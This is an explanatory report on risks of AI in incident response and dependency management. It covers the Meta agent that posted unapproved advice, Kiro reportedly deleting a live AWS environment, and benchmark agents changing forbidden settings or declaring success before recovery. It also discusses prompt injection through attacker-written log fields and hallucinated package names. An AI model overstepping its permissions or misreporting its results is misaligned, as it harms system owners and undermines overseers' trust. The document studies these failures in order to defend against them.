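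Amazon disputes much of this account. It says that the meeting was routine, that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS, and that it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It says only one incident involved AI, when an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon considers the cause of that incident unrelated to AI and says the problem was that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. It has since updated its internal guidance.

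Neither account identifies which incident involved the wiki, so the six-hour outage can't be blamed on it. Even so, Amazon's own version shows that the engineer followed advice drawn from old documentation without checking it. Checking the wiki page's date or the live system might have exposed the problem. Amazon is right that one engineer's mistake shouldn't spread so far, but limiting the damage doesn't make the advice more accurate. The AWS outage involving the coding agent Kiro was a separate case.

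### Meta's unapproved forum answer

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported from internal communications and an incident report. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, employees had access to company and user data that they weren't authorized to see.

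Meta classed this as a SEV1 incident, its second-highest severity level, according to The Verge's article *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), in the AI Incident Database. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said nobody had mishandled user data. Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

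Clayton argued that the agent did nothing except answer a question. A footer identified the answer as automated, and Clayton said the incident wouldn't have happened if the engineer who acted on it had known better or done other checks. That may be true, but the agent had already skipped one check by posting without approval, and the remaining check depended on someone who had no obligation to test the answer. Labels like the footer also have limits, because people can know that a text came from an AI and still follow it.

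In both cases, a person took the harmful step, but neither company's account describes anyone testing the advice before acting on it.

Software can do some of this testing. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes software that checks a model's proposed actions against the system's constraints and predictions of what will happen next. If these don't agree well enough, the software withholds the action and seeks outside feedback. The constraints need to come from the live system, because a planner that takes them from an outdated wiki will approve outdated advice.

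### Text that attackers can write

Outsiders may have written some of the text in the logs and tickets that an AI reads. A web server, for example, logs the page address that a visitor requests, and the visitor can put almost any text in it. If a model treats this text as an instruction or a fact, an attacker can influence the summary. In tests with the small model GPT-4o mini, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found that summarizing logs was substantially more vulnerable to such manipulation than classifying them or recommending repairs.

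No instruction to the model can reliably prevent this, so it's better to limit the harm a misled model can cause. The summarizing tool should have no permission to change anything. Software can remove free-text fields that the summary doesn't need and label any remaining ones that outsiders can write to. Any claim that suspicious activity is legitimate should be supported by a record that outsiders can't edit, such as the company's own calendar of planned changes. Responders should also be able to open the original log without going through the AI.

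### Making a summary checkable

Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, drew up criteria for SOC reports from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. The criteria include supporting evidence, investigation methods that a third party can review, and explicit assumptions and constraints. They also include a clear and persuasive conclusion, which a language model can easily write even when the conclusion is wrong.

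Linking every claim in an AI summary to a log entry is a useful first step. A program can check that the entry exists and has the right account and time, but passing this check doesn't prove that the entry supports the claim. For example, "The attacker copied 212 payroll files (line 5)" could pass even if line 5 doesn't show that any files were copied, a mistake that anyone who opened the entry would quickly see.

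Links don't show what the summary left out, so the program should also list important entries that the summary doesn't cite. It could start with failed actions and the latest activity on each affected account. For the Singapore incident, this list would include lines 7 and 10.

The summary also needs a list of the logs, accounts and times it covers, and of any searches that failed. The software that ran the searches should write this list, because the model's output may omit these gaps. The end time is especially important in an ongoing attack. A summary written at 10:25 couldn't have included line 10, but anyone relying on it at 10:35 would need to know it was out of date.

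The phrasing of a question can also mislead a model. When Jajodia and colleagues prepared their investigations, they rewrote questions that assumed an attack had taken a particular form. For example, they first asked whether there was any evidence of port scanning, and then which address was responsible. A responder should likewise ask whether the attacker copied any files before asking how many.

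Advice based on internal documents should show when somebody last confirmed that each document was accurate, since the date of the last edit may only reflect a corrected typo. It also helps to show when the system each document describes last changed. An old page can still be accurate if the system is the same, but even a two-month-old page may be useless if engineers rebuilt the system last week.

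Nobody has time to check every sentence of an AI summary during an attack, so the incident lead should choose the two or three claims that the next action depends on and have those checked. Suppose the lead wants to tell executives that the attacker has lost access. This is true only if the attacker has no open sessions on m.roux's and a.klein's accounts and no other account shows sign-ins from the same device. A responder checks these claims directly in the sign-in service. If any of them is wrong, the lead delays the message and the team corrects every copy of the summary.

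The AI label should stay at the top of the text wherever people copy it, with a record of what somebody has checked, such as "AI draft, covers logs to 10:31. N. Adeyemi confirmed at 10:40 that m.roux has no open sessions." A ticket system can store AI text in its own field and add the label to every copy. Cisco also recommends starting a new AI session for each report, because it found material from one incident in the report on another, even after someone had deleted the earlier notes.

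## Letting AI contain attacks and repair systems

A response agent can act on live systems instead of advising a person. It might isolate a laptop from the network, or delete and rebuild a server. If an action is wrong, the team has to repair its effects, whereas it could have ignored bad advice. Some repairs take far longer than others.

### Common actions and the cost of mistakes

| Action | What a mistaken use can cost | How to reverse it |
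|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | One person's work, or a whole office's if the machine is a shared server | Release it from the security console, if the console can still reach it |
| Disable an account | The owner can't work; if a program uses the account, its jobs stop, perhaps without anyone noticing | Re-enable the account and rerun the missed jobs |
| Block an address | Everyone behind that address loses access, which may mean a whole company | Delete the block, though lost sales may not return |
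| Change a configuration | Programs that relied on the old setting break | Restore the saved version and correct any data written in the meantime |
| Rebuild a service | Recent data disappears, along with evidence of how an attacker got in | Restore a backup, if there is one that works |

The same command can be trivial on one machine and disastrous on another. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes a response agent for security operations centers, gives the example of quarantining a network's only DNS server, the machine that translates names such as example.com into addresses. Most programs on that network would soon stop working.

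Some actions that sound harmless are hard to undo. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores repair actions from 0 to 1 by how easy they are to reverse. Returning a configuration to an earlier version scores 0.90, but restarting a service scores 0.10. The scores are rough, since they rest on 30 hand-labeled recoveries. The low score for restarts still makes sense, because *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) points out that a restart can corrupt work in progress.

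### How often agents take the wrong action

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, gave four models tools to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts, then ran each model through 40 simulated attacks. Depending on the model, 45–82.5% of the runs included at least one wrong containment action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, partly because it contained nothing in 37.5% of its runs. Each model took at least one wrong action in 70–83% of the runs in which it acted. In those runs, the models always identified the real threat but often acted against harmless targets too. The models are now about a year old, and every scenario included text planted to mislead them, so error rates in ordinary use may well be lower.

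Newer models still make many mistakes when they repair systems. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 repair tasks in running business applications. A repair counted only if the service recovered, the fix lasted and the agent made only permitted changes. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 64.3% of the time. Across all agents, 1,948 of 3,000 attempts failed. In 448 of these failures the agent changed a setting it wasn't allowed to change, and in 782 the fix stopped working after a restart or when the fault was triggered again.

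Even agents that made every correct change failed 41% of the time. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by continuing to change settings after fixing the problem. Fu and colleagues also cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

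Repair is much harder when several faults occur at once. For *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced about 60 overlapping faults into each of three demonstration applications. No method repaired more than 2.4% of them in time, and 6 of the 18 combinations of agent and model left users with worse service than if nobody had intervened. The test was deliberately harsh, with about six faults active at any moment and each disappearing after 4 to 12 minutes. The models were also fairly cheap.

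Results from Microsoft's own cloud network look far better. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports that agents there resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of these affected customers. Malik works on that network and doesn't publish the number of incidents, so it's hard to judge how strong the result is. The agents also work under much tighter limits than the agents in the tests, using playbooks drawn from engineers' past repairs and checked against historical data.

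Security repairs are also difficult because an attacker may have left several ways back in. *SecRespond* (2026) tested agents on compromised machines and found that they could identify the problems behind the alerts but struggled to complete the cleanup.

### The Kiro outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. This account comes from four people who spoke to the Financial Times, as relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions. The engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such a change.

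Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

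| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 13 hours | "Brief", with no duration given |
| Agent's action | Deleted and recreated the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Permissions | The agent had the engineer's | The engineer's were too broad |
| Second approval | Not needed | Mandatory since the outage |
| Cause | Engineers let an AI agent act without intervention | User error, with AI involved by coincidence |

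Both accounts indicate that overly broad permissions allowed a damaging change and that no second person had to review it first. These points matter most for prevention. The accounts disagree about whether AI was to blame, but both explanations could be true. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement doesn't address the reported deletion.

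It is also unclear whether Kiro requested approval this time. The engineer may have approved the deletion without understanding it, or may have changed the default so that Kiro didn't need approval. A better approval prompt could help only in the first case.

The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

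### Acting directly or proposing a change

On its developer blog, AWS published a safer workflow that includes Kiro. One agent investigates an alarm and writes a repair plan. Kiro then edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it. After a developer reads and merges the request, the deployment pipeline applies the change to the live system.

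Kiro may change at most three files, and it may not add files, delete anything or edit the files that control the workflow. If the plan is ambiguous, it should change nothing. These rules are in an instruction file for the model. The automatic checks that AWS lists cover the number of files, the protected files and the syntax, so the ban on deletions seems to depend on the model following instructions and the developer noticing if it doesn't. A ban on deleting files also doesn't protect live systems, because a one-line edit to an infrastructure template can make AWS replace a database.

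AWS says the whole cycle takes "minutes rather than hours" but doesn't say how much of that time is review. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent finds the cause of an outage in 5 minutes. If it can act directly, it applies the fix a minute later and the service is back after 6 minutes. If it has to propose the change, preparing the proposal might take 5 minutes, an engineer might take 15 to wake up, read it and merge it, and deployment might take another 5, so the service is back after 30 minutes.

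Review adds 24 minutes in this example, while the AWS interruption reportedly lasted 780 minutes (13 hours). When a service is down during review, review saves time overall if it prevents a 13-hour outage at least once in about 32 repairs. The earlier formula for deciding whether review is worthwhile is more complete because it also includes the reviewer's catch rate.

Direct action prevents the harm that would happen during those 24 minutes, which matters most when an attacker is still active. Criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move to other systems, so a 30-minute wait would often be too long. If the AI proposes a change instead, a reviewer can stop the mistakes they spot, such as a deletion or an edit to the wrong service. The proposal also records the old version, which makes many mistakes easier to reverse.

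It makes sense to let an agent take a few narrow actions directly to contain attacks, but to have it propose most repairs for review. In the AWS workflow, the pull request description comes from the investigating agent's reasoning. To avoid a repeat of Amazon's outdated-wiki incident, the reviewer also needs the graphs and logs from the failing service and a list of everything the change will replace.

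### Controls on a response agent

The agent first needs its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer who starts it. Malik describes agents with separate identities that work only on certain data centers or types of device. If Kiro had used an account that couldn't delete environments, its attempt to delete one would have failed. Separate accounts also let a team cut off an agent during an incident without locking out the engineer.

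The next control is a list of permitted actions. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) allows its agents seven actions, including restarting a service, limiting its traffic and returning it to an earlier version. Actions that nobody can safely reverse need separate approval. The list should also specify which systems each action may affect. In the test by Tian and colleagues, no agent attempted a forbidden operation, but with one design up to 35% of actions affected services outside the incident being handled.

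Software should show what a containment action will affect before running it. *SENTINEL-RL* tries each containment command on a simulated copy of the network. This preview can be wrong if the copy is inaccurate. If nobody recorded that the payroll run uses a certain account, disabling that account will look harmless. Recent activity can fill some of these gaps, for example by showing that the account ran 14 jobs last week.

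A cap limits how many systems one decision can touch. It has to count systems and not commands, because a single command can block 65,536 addresses or disable a group of 800 accounts. The cap should also be a fixed number. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* uses a relative measure instead:

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

Here B is the number of systems an action could affect, B_max is the largest B among the actions being considered, and r is the reversibility score. The agent may act alone if the resulting confidence is at least 0.6. A restart has an r of 0.10, so if no other option would affect more systems, its confidence is 0.10 and a person must review it. But if the agent also considers an action that would affect three times as many systems, the restart's confidence rises to 0.70 and it goes ahead without review, even though it is no safer than before.

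Containment should expire unless somebody renews it. An agent might block an address for an hour and ask an analyst to confirm the block within that time. Expiry keeps a forgotten block from shutting out customers for months, but it can also let an attacker back in, so the default should depend on the action. A block on an address that many customers share can lapse if nobody answers, but a machine with confirmed malware should stay isolated while the system calls a second analyst.

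Rollback needs testing before anyone depends on it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback as a tested recovery procedure and calls for teams to identify irreversible effects before they switch an agent on. *SENTINEL-RL* has the agent write a reversal script for every action, which an analyst can run with one click. That script is itself an unverified output, and someone will probably run it in a hurry. It is safer to write a reversal script for each permitted action in advance and test it every few months. The team should also keep checking the service after a repair, including after a restart, because many fixes in *Incident-Arena* didn't last.

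Before an irreversible step, a second person should see the preview and approve the exact command. AWS made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage, but *The Stack* points out that AWS did not say who counts as a peer. The reviewer should understand the affected system, should not have taken part in the agent's session, and should be free to refuse without proposing a better repair. Overnight approval requires two qualified people on call. An organization that can't afford this should not let its agents take irreversible actions at night.

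### The November 2026 outages and the pressure to skip review

These controls are easiest to skip when work is urgent. TechTarget reports on a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 96% said they don't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it.

Security patches create similar pressure, because AI now finds flaws faster than many organizations can test the fixes. In November 2026, several large outages happened within a week, and officials and experts partly blamed rushed patches. The table lists the stated causes, mostly from KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

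| Date | System | Stated cause | Link to rushed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 11 | Microsoft 365 | A failed server upgrade, traced to a defect in a network fix that Microsoft began deploying in the summer | Not established |
| Nov. 13 | US air traffic control | A new router that flooded older ones | Not established |
| Nov. 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Stated by a senator's office and anonymous sources |
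| Nov. 17 | Apple | An internal update | Not established |
| Nov. 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | Stated publicly by the director of national intelligence |

The evidence is strongest for the NSA. In October, US agencies urged organizations to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems failed to come back up after being patched and that this was what happened at the NSA, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The agency itself mentioned only maintenance.

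The explanation for the bank outages is less certain. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked them to botched patches. The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress in closed briefings that attempts to fix AI-found flaws caused the outages. According to The Insider, the Sun relied on three anonymous sources. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug and did not mention a patch.

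The other outages are weak examples of rushed patching. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents" and did not explain what the summer's network fix was for. The air traffic failure began with a newly installed router, and investigators did not yet know why it malfunctioned, according to The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026).

AI helped find some of the flaws, but none of these accounts of the outages describes an AI agent choosing or installing a patch on its own. Forlini notes that it is unclear what the people who approved the patches knew. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If that was true here, the approvers reviewed these patches in name only, but Shah was describing a general problem, not a documented decision at the NSA or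 a bank.

There is better evidence that testing suffers under this pressure. In The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, which sells automated attack testing, said emergency patches reach core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

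A team can relieve some of the pressure by rushing fewer patches. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%. Those flaws should be fixed first, especially on systems that outsiders can reach. Delaying the other patches carries some risk, because attackers now use language models to work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes.

Even an emergency patch can get a short test. An engineer can install it on one machine of each type, restart the machine and check that its main services work. If Clayton's explanation is right, a test like this might have caught the NSA's problem. If there isn't time for that, the team can take the affected system offline, as US agencies advised for the PHP flaws. If someone senior still decides to skip the test, the team should note in the change record that nobody tested the patch and name the person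 who will test it the next day.

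## Checking the software packages that coding agents choose

As a side effect of routine work, a coding agent can bring in code by someone nobody at the company has heard of, whereas an emergency patch at least comes from a supplier the company already relies on.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let a booking site's customers save appointments to their calendars:

1. The agent decides that it needs a library for calendar files and picks a package name and version, from memory or by looking them up.
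2. It writes both into the project's manifest, the file that lists its dependencies, or runs an install command that does so.
3. The package manager, the program that installs packages, downloads the package and its own dependencies from a registry.
4. Any install scripts inside those packages run.
5. The agent writes code that uses the library and runs the project's tests.
6. The agent opens a pull request, and a colleague reads it.

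Code from the package can first run at step 4, before anyone reads the change. Both npm's lifecycle scripts and Python's build hooks run this early (tianpan.co, *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists*, 2026). A malicious script could copy the cloud keys and registry tokens that the agent's environment typically holds.

Developers who typed install commands themselves might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar registry address before pressing Enter. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) argue in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that agents remove that opportunity. In their tests, agents were much better at noticing bad names than bad sources, so a check has to cover the registry address as well as the name. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends checking packages after the agent proposes them and before the install command runs, a step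 that existing controls don't reliably cover.

### Four mistakes that need different evidence

An agent can choose badly in four ways:

- It names a package that doesn't exist. The install fails, unless an attacker has registered the name.
- It names a real package, but the wrong one. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, gives the example of an agent that suggests `unused-imports` to a developer who wants `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. The package with the shorter name was malicious.
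- It picks a version with publicly known security flaws.
- It picks a stale version, meaning one older than the latest release. This may be perfectly safe.

A registry lookup shows only whether a package name exists. Someone has to check who publishes the package to tell whether it is the right one. Download counts are poor evidence of that, since the malicious package `unused-imports` was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. Vulnerability databases list known flaws, and the registry's release dates show whether a version is stale.

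### How often models invent package names

The best-known figures on invented package names cover models from 2023 and 2024. For *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Durnas reports that 38% of the invented names merged two real ones.

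In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and found rates of 3.6–5.0%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others. That is a big improvement for open models but almost none for commercial ones, whose best rate in the earlier study was already 3.6%. Stronger models have come out since April, and the models Churilov tested had no tools for looking anything up.

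These rates depend on what researchers count as an invention. Python code that imports `yaml` is correct, although the package to install is called PyYAML. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after a recount that mainly stopped treating such imports as errors and checked names against the live registries. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that other studies had counted Python's built-in modules, such as `math`, as inventions, which raised the rates by as much as 9.4 percentage points.

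People registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study (1.1%) within about six months. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. If models suggest the registered names as often as the rest, roughly 4 to 6 in every 10,000 package mentions would be of one of those 25 names. A large company's agents could easily name 10,000 packages, and one malicious install script is enough to compromise a system. Some names are better targets for attackers than others. All five models invented the same 104 names, and the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

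The evidence on agents that can look up package names is more limited and older. Park, in *Slopsquatting*, took the ten tasks on which plain models had invented the most names and gave them to coding agents by hand. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the plain models. Cursor, which searched the web and documentation live, did better still but sometimes used the name of a JavaScript package in a Python project. Ten tasks chosen for their difficulty can't provide an everyday error rate, and the models date from the first half of 2025.

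Giving registry data to a model doesn't guarantee a correct package name. Djire and colleagues tried this with eight small open models in four programming languages, and it reduced invented package names in only 18 of the 32 combinations. A larger model would probably use the data better, but an ordinary program can look up the name in the registry and reject it if it isn't there.

### How react-codeshift spread to 237 repositories

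Agents also get package names from files that other people or models wrote. One example is an agent skill, a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. On October 17, 2025, someone added 47 AI-written skills to a public GitHub repository, apparently without human review. At least two included instructions to run `react-codeshift`, a tool that didn't exist. A model had probably merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

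In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced how the file spread. About 100 people forked the repository on GitHub and left the file in place. One user copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. On January 14, 2026, Eriksen registered the name with an empty package so that no attacker could take it. By then, 237 repositories contained the name.

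An unused package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and then none. This one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, attributes these later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, although download counts don't show who made the requests. The package harmed nobody, and none of the repositories belonged to a major project.

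Error rates per answer don't measure this kind of spread. As far as Eriksen could trace, the name entered GitHub in a single commit and then spread as people copied it. An agent that never invents a package name could still read this one in a skill file and run it. The skills also used npx, a command that downloads and runs a package without adding it to the manifest, so a reviewer who checks only manifest changes would miss it. Teams should review skill files as carefully as code and check every package name in them before an agent loads them.

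### Versions with known flaws

A coding agent can choose the right package but the wrong version. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests written by agents and by people in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. They counted only flaws that were already public when the author opened the pull request.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
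| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chosen versions with known flaws | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| Share of those with a fixed version already available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of those that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Dependency changes that removed known flaws | 826 | 1,975 |

The upgrade row matters more than the difference between 2.5% and 1.6%. A major upgrade (such as from version 1 to version 2) often breaks code that uses the package, so an agent's bad choice tends to take more work to correct. One likely reason for bad choices is that models were trained on package versions from years ago. Overall, the agents' changes introduced flaws 98 more times than they removed them, while people's changes removed flaws 1,316 more times than they introduced them.

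The agents and people may have been doing different work, which limits the comparison. People's pull requests added or updated about six dependencies on average, compared with about one for the agents'. This suggests that the human sample contained more bulk maintenance, which would explain some of the fixes. People's flawed choices also included slightly more critical vulnerabilities than the agents' (305 compared with 290).

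Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent-written pull requests added a new dependency. Of the new dependencies, 75% came with a version. Singla and colleagues drew on the same collection of pull requests, but their figures imply about 24,000 additions by agents, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Twist and Zhang covered fewer languages, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. A team that wants to know how many new packages its reviewers will face should count them in its own repositories.

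Models also give poor upgrade advice when they have no live data. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* examines about 37,000 upgrade recommendations. About one in four recommendations from earlier models were for a version that didn't exist, compared with about one in 16 from the best newer models. But the newer models advised no change for about a third of packages, roughly twice as often as before. This was usually harmless, because around 94% of those packages had no known flaws. In the rest, the most cautious models left 800 to 900 critical or high-severity flaws in place.

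Asking a second model would be only a limited check. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended no change for 603 packages with serious flaws, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same advice for 356 of them (59%). A vulnerability database provides independent evidence. Sonatype sells this kind of data, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion, but free databases also exist.

### Stale versions and a check outside the model

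Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how often current agents choose stale package versions. They wrote 60 tasks across six package ecosystems and ran each three times. No task mentioned a dependency. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of the 146 runs in which it used the expected package (29%). OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 such runs (39%).

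Most of the stale versions came from GitHub Actions, a store of ready-made steps for build pipelines, where both agents chose stale versions in all 30 runs. GitHub Actions has no install command that looks up the current version, so the agents wrote one from memory. Without those runs, the stale rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose a stale version on npm or PyPI, usually because it used a command that fetches the latest release. Telling agents to use such commands is therefore an easy improvement, but they can ignore the instruction.

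YUL is a program that enforces the rule from outside the model. It intercepts the manifest before the agent can save it, looks up each package in its registry, and rejects the change if anything is stale or missing. The agent receives the reasons and tries again. The paper's example is a Python manifest with three lines:

```
numpy==1.26.4
pandas<3
numpyfast==0.3
```

The first line demands exactly version 1.26.4 of numpy, a library for numerical work. The latest release is 2.5.4, so YUL rejects the line and suggests that version. The second line allows any pandas release below version 3. The latest is 3.0.6, which the range excludes, so YUL suggests a range from 3.0.6 up to but not including 4.0.0. The third package doesn't exist on PyPI. YUL has no version to suggest and tells the agent to use a real package. If the agent decides that it can do without one, the corrected manifest is:

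```
numpy==2.5.4
pandas>=3.0.6,<4.0.0
```

With YUL installed, the agents ended up with the latest release in 39 of 42 stale Opus runs (93%) and 52 of 54 stale DeepSeek runs (96%). Two of the five failures came from an unusual part of a manifest that YUL didn't read, and one from a deliberate choice of an older version for compatibility.

In the other two, DeepSeek rejected the correction. In 11 runs, it flagged YUL's message as a possible attack planted in the tool's output, once because a version newer than its training data "doesn't sound real". This is an awkward side effect of a sensible precaution, since agents should be suspicious of instructions in tool output. Opus never objected, probably because Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook, a check the user has installed.

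The example also shows what YUL doesn't check. If an attacker registered `numpyfast`, the name would exist and its latest version would pass. The new numpy version could break code written for version 1, and only the project's tests would reveal this. The pandas range also accepts future releases. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a script with an unpinned dependency passed review, and a later, malicious release of that dependency then ran without any change to the script. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package, prevents this as long as the project installs from it.

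### When the latest release is the dangerous one

Suppose an attacker takes over a maintainer's account at 2 a.m. and publishes a malicious version of a popular package. At 10 a.m., an agent writes yesterday's clean version into a manifest. A check that accepts only the latest release rejects the clean version and returns an instruction to install the malicious one.

A cooldown prevents this by refusing a release until it has been public for a set time. A one-day cooldown would block the eight-hour-old release, and the registry may well have removed it by the next morning. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages that were public for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The article also cites a review of 21 well-known incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have kept out most of the short-lived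 malicious releases.

In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait, or cooldown, the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates. The default doesn't apply to security updates (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted a cooldown before it became the default. Of the general delays these projects set, 64% were for seven days.

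Sharma and colleagues object that cooldowns keep projects on stale versions for longer. They do, but a few days matter little compared with the years-old versions that agents sometimes take from their training data. The check can combine the two rules by looking for the newest release that has been public for at least three days and has no known serious flaw. In the example, that is probably yesterday's version or the one before it. A program like YUL could suggest this version instead of the latest one.

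Urgent security fixes need an exception to the three-day cooldown. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the installed version, waiting three days may be more dangerous than installing a fix released eight hours ago. A malicious release can be just as new as a genuine fix, so age can't distinguish them. Evidence that the fix is genuine should come from a vulnerability database entry that names the flaw and the fixed version, because an attacker who controls the maintainer's account can also write the release notes. A person then approves that version, and the cooldown still applies to everything else. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them, and those fixes must wait the full three days.

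GitHub acknowledges that cooldowns do little against backdoors that stay dormant, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. They also depend on a researcher or an automated scanner examining the release during the delay. Dependabot's setting delays only the pull requests that Dependabot opens, so it doesn't protect an agent that runs an install command on a laptop. To cover those installs, the team also has to set the delay in the package manager, which npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv all support. The delay should cover indirect dependencies too. In the March 2026 attack on the npm package axios, the malicious versions pulled in another package, which installed the remote-control software.

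### The order of checks

All the checks belong before the install command, with the fast automatic ones first so that people see only what is left:

1. Existence. The exact name and version are in the registry that the company has approved for that language.
2. Identity. The publisher and the linked source code match the project that the agent meant to use. For packages already on the company's list, a program can compare the publisher with the recorded one.
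3. Age. The release has passed the cooldown. A package name that is itself only weeks old deserves more suspicion than a new release of an old package. Most of the registered names in Churilov's study appeared months after the models had invented them, and three days later any of them would have passed an ordinary cooldown.
4. Known flaws. A vulnerability database lists no serious flaw in this version or in the dependencies it brings with it.
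5. Install scripts. The package installs with scripts turned off. For Python, the equivalent is to accept only prebuilt packages, which don't run the package's own build code during installation.
6. Human approval. Somebody approves any name that is new to the company.

Turning off install scripts only delays a package's code, which still runs when the agent's tests load the package. The agent should therefore work in an environment without cloud keys or registry tokens, at least until the package has passed every check.

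The table applies the checks, with a three-day cooldown, to some common cases.

| What the agent proposes | Decision |
|---|---|
| A name that isn't in the registry | Refuse. The agent may use an approved package or stop and report. |
| A real package that is new to the company | Hold until a person has checked the publisher and the need for it. |
| An approved package, released eight hours ago, with no security advisory | Refuse, and suggest the newest safe release that is at least three days old. |
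| An approved package, released eight hours ago, that fixes a serious flaw in the installed version | Ask a person to approve this version today. |
| A version with a known flaw, when a fixed release has passed the cooldown | Refuse, and suggest the fixed release. |
| An old version without known flaws, kept for compatibility | Allow, with a written reason and a date to reconsider. |
| An approved package that won't work without its install script | Hold until a person has read the script. |

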